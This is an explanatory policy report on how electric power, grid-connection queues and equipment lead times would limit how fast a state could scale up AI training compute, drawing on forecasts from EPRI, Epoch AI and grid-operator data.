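# Electric power and grid connections as a limit on how fast a state could scale up AI training

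## What breakout means and how electricity limits a training run

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over a large body of data until the model has picked up the patterns in it. This computation is called a training run. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it uses the same kind of chips. A recent training run for one of the most capable models takes about 10^26 calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). To finish in a reasonable time, developers spread the work over hundreds of thousands of chips. They house the chips in data centers, the largest of which need as much electricity as a city.

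A state that set out to overtake its rivals in AI would therefore need large amounts of chips, buildings and electricity. New power stations and grid connections often take years to build, so electricity could determine how fast the state scales up. They are also large and in the open, so rivals might see a buildup early.

### Breakout, breakout time and latent capacity

"Breakout" is a term from nuclear diplomacy for a dash by a country with enrichment plants to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time is how long the dash would take. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal would have kept Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years, but by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week". By then Iran had installed more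 centrifuges and built up a stock of partly enriched uranium that needed little further enrichment.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) carries the comparison over to AI: a chip processing data is like a centrifuge enriching uranium, and in both cases the key input is hard to make and so possible to regulate. Applied to AI, breakout means a state's rapid, deliberate push from the AI computing it already has to a training effort large enough to alarm its rivals. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out to the moment the effort has all the working computers it needs. (Some authors use the word more narrowly. For Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a breakout is an advance that the rival does not answer.)

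In both fields, breakout ends before the state has what it is trying to build. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out that nuclear breakout ends with enough uranium gas for a bomb, and that a country would still have to turn the gas into metal, build the device and fit it to a missile. Likewise, a state with all its computers running would still have to train the model. It would also need computing for more than the final training run. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and failed attempts as on the final run.

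*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers, chips or chip factories. But it warns that a state whose AI systems can already do AI research might break out very quickly on limited hardware. In that case, a long wait for electricity would give rivals little protection.

Any serious contender already has some latent capacity, meaning chips, power and buildings that now serve other purposes or stand unused but could be turned to a breakout. It is comparable to Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium. Gan points out that serving customers, improving models and doing safety research all use the same hardware, so a government could move chips from one use to another without building anything. It could also redirect a power station that now supplies a factory, or use a finished data hall that has no tenants yet. An estimate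 of breakout time that leaves out latent capacity will be too long.

### Why rivals care how fast a state could scale

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance. It argues that if the racing state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can impose its will on the rest. Rivals would therefore act before the project was finished, starting with espionage and covert tampering, then launching open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and, as a last resort, physically attacking data centers or their power plants. The paper argues that a state expecting this will not race in the first place, though other strategists doubt that the threat would work.

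Sabotage takes time, because a rival has to notice the buildup, confirm what it is seeing and then act. The Iran negotiators had the same problem. Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, later explained that the one-year goal was meant to leave time for an international response. Gan calls the corresponding interval in AI the response window and calculates how it shrinks. In Gan's example, two countries agree to pause and the one that is behind secretly resumes work. It needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start of the pause, but 5.74 months if it resumes two years in, because both countries keep adding computers during the pause.

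These numbers are hypothetical and based on the assumption that computing capacity, which for Gan includes the electricity to run it, doubles every six months. If a state cannot power new chips at that rate, its rivals have more time than in this example.

### Megawatts, sites and chips

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. By Ostrovsky's figure, an average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, or roughly 1.2 kilowatts on average, so one gigawatt would supply about 800,000 homes. Seattle uses about one gigawatt on average, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

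Such comparisons mix averages with peaks, so they need some care. Ostrovsky equates 1.7 GW with Seattle's peak consumption. Epoch AI equates a rack of AI chips drawing 100 kilowatts with 100 homes, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) equates a future 600-kilowatt rack with only 65, because it assumes homes with everything switched on.

A more important distinction is between IT power and facility power. IT power is what the computers draw, including storage and networking. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is what the site must get from the grid or its own generators. Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50 percent above IT power at the 96 sites it follows. Its example entry for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a gap of 40 percent. Two accurate power figures for the same data center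 can therefore differ by that much.

Epoch AI estimates a site's power by multiplying the rated power of one chip by the number of chips, then by 1.82 for the other equipment in and around the servers, then by the ratio of facility power to IT power. With 100,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each, the chips alone draw 100 MW, all the IT equipment draws 182 MW and, at Abilene's ratio, the site draws about 255 MW. The chips account for roughly 40 percent of the total, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for frontier data centers generally. These figures are for peak demand, which the grid connection has to be able to carry even though average use is 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

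Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The Abilene entry lists 254,674 of them, so each takes about 1.1 kilowatts of facility power, and a million would take a little over 1.1 GW. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and after two such years the same electricity would run nearly twice as many H100-equivalents. A rival who knows only a site's megawatts would therefore have to guess how new its chips are to estimate its computing capacity.

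### From power station to chip

Electricity leaves the power station on high-voltage transmission lines, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which allows thinner cables and reduces losses. According to *The Anatomy of AI Power*, the voltage at the grid end is 110,000 volts or more. At the data center, a substation (a yard of transformers and switches) lowers this to between 11,000 and 35,000 volts. A small business data center draws 1 to 20 MW, but according to IEEE's *Data Center Power*, a site that draws 100 MW or more needs a dedicated substation and a direct connection to the transmission network.

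More transformers then lower the voltage to 415 or 480 volts, the levels used in today's buildings according to SemiAnalysis' *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*. The current passes to the racks through an uninterruptible power supply, which provides power for the seconds between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators. At the racks, it becomes direct current at about 50 volts and reaches the chips. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kilowatts, ten times as much as a rack from 2020, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Because the chips in a training run compute in step, a site's load can swing by tens of megawatts in under a second. The site needs batteries and capacitors to absorb these swings.

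Power can't arrive until every part of the supply is in place, so the slowest part determines how long the wait is. A finished power station, for example, supplies nothing without a transformer at the far end. The parts are delayed for different reasons.

Permits matter most for power supply and grid connections. A power station needs permission to pollute. In the United States, according to Epoch AI, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements, and gigawatt-scale diesel generators could pass that limit within hours. Permitting is also the main cause of delay for transmission lines. A new line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI*, a summary of IEA findings. The connection also needs approval, and the applicant waits in a queue until the grid operator has studied whether the network can carry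 the new load and what upgrades it would require. Spencer and colleagues report waits of five to ten years in many jurisdictions. A determined government could in principle make all these decisions faster, but an approved line would still have to be built.

Scarce equipment is harder for a state to obtain by decree. Spencer and colleagues put delivery times at about five years for a gas turbine and two to three years on average for transformers. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures are hindering the development of transmission grid infrastructure* found waits of up to four years for the largest power transformers, twice as long as in 2021. A state could have manufacturers fill its orders first, which would make other buyers wait longer, but building more factories takes time.

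On-site generation, meaning power made and used at the data center without passing through the public grid, avoids the transmission line and the grid-connection queue, but it still depends on scarce turbines. It may worsen that shortage, since Spencer and colleagues calculate that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines and engines for a 1 GW site.

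Land, building shells, ordinary wiring and cooling equipment come closest to being things that money alone can buy, and money is not the main obstacle for anyone who can afford the chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Abilene site at $32 billion, and Ostrovsky observes that energy is cheap compared with the hardware it runs.

### The longest lead time

The lead time of a piece of equipment or a connection is the time between ordering it and being able to use it. A state in a hurry would order its chips, start its buildings and arrange its power at the same time. Because the three waits overlap, breakout time is the longest of them, not their sum. US intelligence used the same reasoning for Iran under the 2015 deal. It estimated one year for making the uranium and one year for the other work on a weapon, and because Iran could do both in parallel, the total was about one year.

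An invented example shows what follows from this:

| Input | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Chips | 12 months |
| Building | 18 months |
| Power | 30 months |

Breakout time is 30 months because the state has to wait that long for power. If the chip maker delivers in 6 months instead of 12, the chips sit in a warehouse for two years and breakout time doesn't change. Finishing the building early doesn't change it either. Getting power in 24 months cuts breakout time to 24 months, but getting it in 12 months cuts breakout time only to 18, because the building takes 18 months.

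The binding constraint is the input that would shorten breakout time if it alone were relaxed. In the table that is power, until its lead time drops to 18 months. If power and the building both took 30 months, neither would be binding under this definition, because the state would have to speed up both to finish sooner. This is narrower than common usage. Spencer and colleagues call high-end memory chips a binding constraint on the production of AI servers, and the shortage may last until at least late 2027, but it would not delay a state that had already stockpiled its servers. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that turbines, transformers, chips and grid connections are all currently scarce, but scarcity alone does not establish which would arrive last.

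The table simplifies real projects, whose lead times depend on their size. A small project might fit within the state's existing grid connections, while one ten times larger would need new power stations. The waits for different parts of a project also do not always overlap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which a state outside a treaty acquires enough chips before it starts to build, and must then wait for the building and its power.

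Electricity thus limits a breakout if a state rushing to build on its existing latent capacity would get power later than chips and buildings. It also matters whether rivals could detect the new power supply early enough to act. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that satellites could easily observe a giant project in the desert. The nuclear case gives some reason for caution, because the one-year breakout estimate for Iran assumed it would use declared facilities, while the US government long thought a secret plant was the more likely route.

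## Calculations and forecasts of the power a training run needs

How long a state would wait for electricity depends partly on how much it needs. For a single training run, a short formula gives the amount:

Power = training compute ÷ (duration × utilization × peak operations per joule)

Training compute is the total number of calculations, or operations, in the run, and duration is the run's length in seconds. Utilization is the chips' actual speed as a share of their theoretical top speed. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Peak operations per joule is the number of operations the hardware could do at top speed with one joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. This energy has to include what the whole facility uses, not only the IT equipment.

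### A worked example

A training run of 10^27 operations would need about 290,000 H100 chips if it lasted 100 days at 40 percent utilization. That many operations is twice what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known in late 2025. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40 percent utilization it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days.

How much power to allow per chip is less clear. The chip alone is rated at 700 watts. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American nonprofit, estimates 1,275 watts including the rest of the server. Elsewhere, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 2.5 to cover networking, cooling and losses as well, which gives 1,750 watts. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip the run needs 0.38 GW, and at 1.75 kilowatts it needs 0.51 GW. The lower figure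 is close to IT power, so a grid operator would plan for a figure nearer the higher one. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis falls in between, with 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

Utilization of 40 percent is also somewhat optimistic, since EPRI reports 30 to 40 percent for most large runs. At 30 percent, the same run needs 0.5 to 0.7 GW.

The formula gives roughly the right number of chips for a real training run. EPRI puts the training of xAI's Grok 3 at about 4 × 10^26 operations over perhaps 120 days. At 40 percent utilization, that would take about 96,000 H100s, and xAI used at least 100,000. This is a weak check because the operation count is an outside estimate and may have been calculated from the number of chips and days.

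A run ten times larger, at 10^28 operations, would need 4 to 5 GW on H100s but much less on newer chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that 10 GW could run about 3.7 million of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks, which together would perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second. That is 2 × 10^12 operations per joule. A speed that high implies 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but take about half the energy. The table gives the results for 100 days at 40 percent utilization.

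| Operations | Chip and number format | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | H100, 16-bit | 290,000 | 0.4–0.5 GW |
| 10^28 | H100, 16-bit | 2.9 million | 4–5 GW |
| 10^28 | Blackwell, 16-bit | 1.1 million | 2.9 GW |
| 10^28 | Blackwell, 8-bit | 540,000 | 1.4 GW |

Chips newer than Blackwell would need even less power. The number format alone can double the estimated power, so a rival would have to guess both the format and the age of the chips.

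### The EPRI and Epoch AI forecast

The EPRI study forecasts power needs by applying the same formula to growth rates. The annual growth factor for power is the growth factor for training compute divided by those for duration and efficiency. In recent years compute has grown about fourfold a year, durations by 26 percent and efficiency by 40 percent, so power should have grown by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27-fold a year. The measured power of the largest runs grew 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025. GPT-4's training cluster drew about 22 MW in early 2023, and Grok 3's drew about 150 MW two years later.

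For the years to 2030, the study assumes that compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. It also assumes that efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year, where the higher figure allows for a switch to 8-bit numbers, and that training runs lengthen by 10 to 20 percent a year. A simulation repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and combines them. In the median result, the power needed grows 2.6-fold a year, and 80 percent of the results lie between 2.2 and 2.9.

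The small difference between these rates compounds over several years. From a trend value of about 80 MW at the start of 2025, the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW in 2028. In 2030, it would need about 4 GW at the low rate and about 16 GW at the high rate.

The forecast is steeper than the historical trend mainly because it assumes developers will add chips rather than make training runs much longer. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days, and developers who fear being overtaken will not want to wait much longer. EPRI concedes that they might also accept slower growth in compute, which would keep power closer to the old trend. A separate Epoch AI count of AI supercomputers, which Human Progress summarizes, found that power needs were doubling every year. That growth is slower but starts from a higher level, and it leads to 9 GW for the largest machine in 2030.

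The assumption about compute matters most, and it could prove wrong. If fourfold growth continued, training clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Developers have also begun to get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which shifts demand from training to inference. EPRI argues that these "reasoning" models also need large training runs, and that compute kept growing through earlier changes of method. But it considers a slowdown almost certain by the 2030s and possible before then.

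For all AI in the United States, the study starts from about 5 GW in 2025, half of an assumed world total of 10 GW, and extends four trends to 2030. Growth in installed chips leads to 60 GW, and an aggressive expansion of chip production leads to 70 GW. Spending by the largest cloud companies leads to 50 GW if it keeps rising by 40 percent a year, but only 30 GW if it rises by 5 percent, as Bloomberg Intelligence projected. The study's headline figure of more than 50 GW is therefore closer to a middle estimate than a minimum. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a think-tank analysis, attributes the wide range of such estimates to several interacting factors, including the capacity of the power sector. That capacity matters because AI companies base their requests for electricity partly on how much they think they can get.

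### The forecast against 2026 data

So far the largest sites have grown about as fast as the forecast implies. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Measured only from the first record (237 MW in August 2024) to the latest (1,037 MW in October 2026), growth was slightly less than a doubling each year. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, holds the current record. OpenAI's Abilene site, which EPRI listed as due to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, had about 824 MW of IT power by November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Including cooling and losses, that is about 1.15 GW.

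It is harder to tell whether the runs themselves are on track. EPRI's range, extended to late 2026, implies that the largest run draws roughly 0.35 to 0.6 GW. New Carlisle could supply at least two runs of that size, but developers can divide a large site among many jobs, and they often do not disclose how many chips a run used.

The forecast of a 1 to 2 GW run in 2028 looks safe, because Microsoft plans to have 2,263 MW of IT power at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by the middle of that year. The forecast for 2030 is more doubtful. No site that Epoch AI tracks has plans for 4 GW, and on current plans the power of the largest site grows only about 1.6-fold a year between now and mid-2028. However, Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, and Abilene's developer allowed about two years for construction, so a 4 GW site for 2030 might not be counted yet.

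Total AI capacity is above EPRI's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, whereas EPRI's figure of 10 GW would have grown to only about 17 GW by then, even on EPRI's faster trends. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's estimate includes chips that buyers had not yet switched on and allows more overhead per chip. Ostrovsky, writing in July 2026, extends the trend to 100 GW for American AI data centers by the end of the decade, twice EPRI's headline figure.

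### Better chips, longer runs and better algorithms

A state short of electricity could change the other terms in the formula, most dependably by using more efficient chips. The efficiency gain of roughly 40 percent a year applies to the most widely used AI chips, and EPRI reports 26 percent across a broader set. Nvidia's B200 does 62 percent more computation per watt than the H100, which came out two years earlier. There is less left to save elsewhere in the data center. Google's facilities, for example, already use only about 10 percent more power than the computers inside them. A state in a hurry would have to use the chips it could get, and if it requisitioned older ones from companies, it would need more power for the same run.

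Making the run longer requires no extra hardware, and doubling its duration halves the power it needs. EPRI cites an earlier analysis that found no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms, finish on the same day and have the better model. Over 14.5 months, the 10^27 run in the example would need only about 115 MW on H100s, less than Colossus drew for Grok 3.

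Companies avoid runs that long because their competitors release new models every few months, but a state facing a long wait for a grid connection might accept one. Suppose it has half the power it wants. It can start now and finish in 200 days, or wait for the other half and then finish in 100. Waiting gets the model sooner only if the rest of the power arrives within 100 days, and even then the state would do better to start at once and add chips as it can. Accepting a longer run shortens the state's breakout time, because it needs fewer working computers, but it then waits longer for the finished model.

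Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. EPRI cites an estimate that, for language models, this amount falls by two-thirds every year. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for a model of similar ability, and needed only around 3 MW. If the trend holds, a model that takes 10^28 operations to train today will take about 10^27 in two years.

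Developers have so far used such savings to train larger models, so their power use has kept rising. If a state attempting a breakout is aiming for a fixed level of ability, the power it needs falls quickly as algorithms improve. Better algorithms help it little if it wants to get ahead of its rivals, because the rivals can use them too.

### Spreading a run over several sites

These measures reduce the power a run needs, but a very large run may still need more than any one place can provide. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW "would take some work". A developer can instead draw power in several places at once. According to EPRI, Google trained Gemini 1.5 across data centers in separate metropolitan areas. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another example of training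 across many sites and contrasts it with Grok 3, which xAI trained at a single site.

Epoch AI worked through a much larger case, a 10 GW run on 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would sit near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. One of these plants, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces about 2 percent of the electricity it could in a year because it runs only when demand peaks. A 4,800-kilometer ring of dedicated fiber-optic cable would connect the sites.

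The method, called data parallelism, gives every site a full copy of the model. Each site works through its own share of each batch of training data and calculates how the model should change. The sites exchange only these changes over the long cables, then combine the changes and update all the copies before starting the next batch.

Whether this slows the run depends on how long the exchange takes compared with the computing. Epoch AI's hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and needs about 1.8 million updates. In a 100-day run, that leaves just under five seconds for each update. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. With links that carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of the computing time. Even if computing stopped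 during each exchange, the run would take at most 105 days instead of 100. Fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

The 5 percent loss is a design target that Epoch AI chose, not a measurement. Nvidia tested a similar method in 2025, but with only two data centers, 1,000 kilometers apart, and a model less than a hundredth of that size. Epoch AI acknowledges that more links mean more failures and that permits for interstate cables would be complicated. It also doubts that the operators of these power plants would be willing to lend so much capacity. The network could also cost more than Epoch AI estimates. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers.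 That is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate, though the deals presumably cover much more than one training network.

A state could not simply use the public internet instead. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection, a site could send updates for a model of only about 560 million parameters each second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that internet-based training is growing about 20-fold a year and could technically work for the largest models, but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power to train them this decade.

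Companies prefer to train at a single site when one is available, and in November 2025 Epoch AI calculated that they could keep doing so for about two years. Grok 4 took about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If that number grew fivefold a year, the largest run two years later would take 2.5 million, and Epoch AI expected Fairwater to have twice that. By June 2026, Epoch AI's schedule showed no site passing 2.5 million until November 2027, when a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 3.5 million. The calculation still holds, but with a smaller margin. The computing capacity of the largest site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than training compute, so if both trends continue, the largest runs will eventually need more than one site.

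Spreading a run across several sites lets a state use power from anywhere on its territory instead of bringing several gigawatts to one place, though it does not reduce the total power the run needs. This helps states with a lot of latent capacity. If, as EPRI assumes, about half of the 30 GW of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States, American sites already had about ten times the power needed for a 10^28 run in 8-bit. The government could do such a run without building a power station, but it would have to take chips away from other work and link enough of the sites with fast fiber.

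### The cost of power and the cost of delay

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. In *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, Bye puts the cost of a 1 GW site at about $3.5 billion for a gas power plant, $10 billion for the data center itself and $20 billion for the chips. Doubling the cost of the plant would make the whole project only about 10 percent more expensive.

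Idle chips, on the other hand, lose value quickly. EPRI reports that the computing power a dollar buys has been growing by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, chips bought for $20 billion and left in a warehouse for a year could then be replaced for about $15.4 billion. The $4.6 billion loss is more than the price of the gas plant. It equals about 53 cents for every kilowatt-hour a 1 GW site could use in a year, whereas American electricity has cost roughly 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour over the past two decades, in today's money. An owner who already has the chips could therefore pay about four times the usual price for electricity in that first year and be no worse off than if they had waited.

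A careful buyer would avoid that loss by having the chips delivered when the power was ready. But a company would still lose a year of revenue, and a state would lose a year of its lead.

Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that American investment in AI infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, and that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Ostrovsky identifies grid connection points as the bottleneck. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* likewise argues that America has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to data centers.

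A buyer willing to pay so much can also use options that other customers would reject as too expensive, such as generating power on site while waiting for the grid. Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Electricity would delay a rich and determined buyer only where no faster source was available at any price.

### Whether the power would arrive in time

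EPRI's forecast covers demand and does not model supply limits in detail. The study says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, even when spread over many sites. The historical trend does not settle this either, because it includes only runs that got the power they needed. If shortages had already been holding developers back, the trend would be a little flatter, but we could not identify the cause from the trend alone.

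Other estimates take supply into account. Epoch AI cites its earlier analysis of power bottlenecks, which concluded that compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030, with runs of more than 5 GW. Bye looked at where 5 GW data centers could go in the United States and expected at most three by 2030, and possibly none. Both are estimates of what companies could build by 2030 under normal rules, which a government in a hurry might change.

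The formula does not account for how long a state waits for its grid connection, so the 10^28 run on Blackwell chips needs 1.4 GW whether the wait is six months or six years.

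## Grid records: how long a connection takes

American grid operators publish lists of projects waiting to connect. Researchers have tracked older requests to connect power stations to see how many succeeded and how long they took. These records are the most direct evidence of how long a developer waits for electricity under normal rules.

Most of the evidence on large customers comes from two grid operators, PJM and ERCOT. PJM runs the largest American grid, which stretches from Chicago east to New Jersey and south to North Carolina and includes the data centers of Northern Virginia. ERCOT runs the grid that supplies about 90 percent of Texas's electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM and five other regional operators, while the state of Texas is ERCOT's main regulator.

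### A 1 GW request from application to power

Applying for 1 GW from the grid for a new data center can be very easy. In Texas, a company only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. In PJM's area, the utilities that own the power lines are mainly responsible for studying large customers. FERC objected in June 2026 that PJM's rules seemed unreasonable because they lacked provisions on how such customers apply and how the studies work (*Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*).

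The studies that come next follow a similar sequence on every major grid, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Engineers add the new site to a computer model of the network, simulate the hours of highest demand and look for lines or transformers that would overload. They estimate the cost of upgrading these, and the developer decides whether to go on. In a second study, engineers work out how to connect the site physically and produce another quote. If the developer accepts it, the two sides sign a connection agreement and the utility starts work.

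The quote can change later, because each study assumes that earlier applicants will go ahead with their own upgrades. When one of them withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies of the projects behind it in the queue. In an extreme case, the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running. Many operators now study power stations in groups, so that a single withdrawal has less effect.

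Who should pay for the upgrades is disputed. The Department of Energy proposed in October 2025 that large customers pay for all of them, according to the law firm White & Case. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that Cornell University researchers estimated that in 2025 data centers on four grids paid only 38 percent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. Even a bill of several hundred million dollars would be small compared with the cost of the chips. For a state attempting a breakout, the dispute would matter mainly if it delayed the agreement.

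The utility then has to get transformers for the site's substation, which usually take two to three years to arrive, or up to four for the largest. If the studies show that a new transmission line is needed, that takes four to eight years.

How long a connection takes depends heavily on when the utility orders the transformer. Suppose the studies and the transformer each take three years. A utility that waits for a signed agreement after the studies before ordering will finish in six years. If it orders on the day of the application, it could finish in three, but it might be left with an expensive transformer and no customer. A state in a hurry would probably accept that risk, since it could use a spare transformer somewhere else.

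When the work is complete, the operator approves the site to energize, or start taking power. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts sites with this approval separately from those already operating, because some sites get approval before they can use it.

The total wait for a large customer varies widely by location. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, a very crowded area, said in 2024 that its largest new data centers could wait up to seven years. Developers generally expect a project to take one to two years, but Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that 50 to 60 percent of data center projects would probably take longer. Some of the delay comes from inexperience. Demand for electricity hardly grew for about 25 years, and the consultant Rob Gramlich said utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" during that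 time.

### Separate queues for power stations and customers

New power stations and new large customers wait in separate queues, and a data center can suffer from delays in both.

The records for power stations are more complete. Every year, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counts the power stations and batteries waiting to connect, using data from grids with about 98 percent of the country's generating capacity. According to the American Public Power Association, the total was 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW two years earlier. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), which counts somewhat differently, gives 1,919 GW for the end of June 2026.

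The queue is shrinking, but the waits are still long. The median time since application was well over three years for power stations that signed a connection agreement in 2025, and more than five years for those that began operating. Works in Progress reports that the median power station in 2005 needed less than 20 months. Seel (2025) points out in *Queued Up* that the connection process dates from 2003 and suited a system with fewer and larger power stations.

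Of the capacity in grid connection requests made between 2000 and 2020, 75 percent had been withdrawn by the end of 2025 and only 13 percent was operating. The waiting times exclude withdrawn projects, some of which might have waited even longer.

This queue is for power stations, but delays in it also affect data centers. If new power stations connect late, the grid operator may not have enough generation to promise a data center a reliable supply. A developer that builds its own power station to feed the grid also has to wait for that station to be connected. On-site generation with no link to the grid avoids both queues.

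For large customers, the most detailed public figures come from ERCOT. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the position in April 2026:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
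| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

These figures can't yet give a reliable completion rate because most requests in ERCOT's large load queue are too recent. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 it had reached an estimated 474 GW, according to Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026).

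A state could start with the 3.2 GW that has been approved but is not yet operating, because it has already been through the queue. This is more than twice the 1.4 GW that a 10^28 training run would need on Blackwell chips in 8-bit. The state could probably not use all of it for AI, since the sites may be scattered and some may belong to factories or other customers.

### Why the totals are inflated

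ERCOT's record demand is about 85.5 GW (The Energy Mag, *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests*, 2026). Large customers have therefore asked for more than five times as much power as the Texas grid has ever supplied at once.

Many of these requests are duplicates. A developer may apply in several places, intending to build only where the connection is cheapest or fastest. Others are speculative, because the developer does not yet have a customer for the data center. Suppose three developers compete to build the same 1 GW data center for an AI company, and each applies at four locations. The queue grows by 12 GW, but at most 1 GW will be built.

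Developers have more reason to file extra connection requests when waits are long and they can't predict how long a connection will take or what it will cost. These extra requests then lengthen the wait for everyone. Grid operators have responded by asking for larger deposits, proof of access to land and disclosure of duplicate requests.

It is hard to say how much of the 474 GW in the Texas queue will be built. If large customers' projects were completed at the same rate as power stations, 13 percent, they would add about 62 GW, or nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand. The true rate might well be lower, since joining the queue was so easy. Neither the queue's total nor its growth is a good measure of how much AI capacity is coming, and a rival that took the 474 GW at face value would badly overestimate what the United States could build.

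### Does the United States have enough electricity?

Works in Progress gives two main reasons for thinking that the problem is delivering electricity rather than producing it. Operators build their grids for peaks that last only a few hours a year, so much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. Crowded transmission lines also keep some cheap power from reaching customers, so operators have to run nearer, more expensive power stations instead. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45 percent more than the year before.

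The grid operator ERCOT expects to be unable to meet demand in the summer of 2028. PJM, another grid operator, holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when needed. The auction for 2027/28 ended 6.6 GW short of PJM's reliability requirement, according to a FERC order (2026).

These shortfalls apply to the hours when the grid is under the most strain, so it can still have plenty of spare electricity during the rest of the year. A data center that needs full power in every hour adds to the shortage, but one that can stop drawing from the grid during the worst hours may not.

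Works in Progress also blames slow connections for part of the shortage. PJM's auction in 2025 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before, while many gigawatts of renewable projects had been in the queue for five years or more. According to the article, connecting 30 percent of those projects would have cut the auction's cost by 63 percent.

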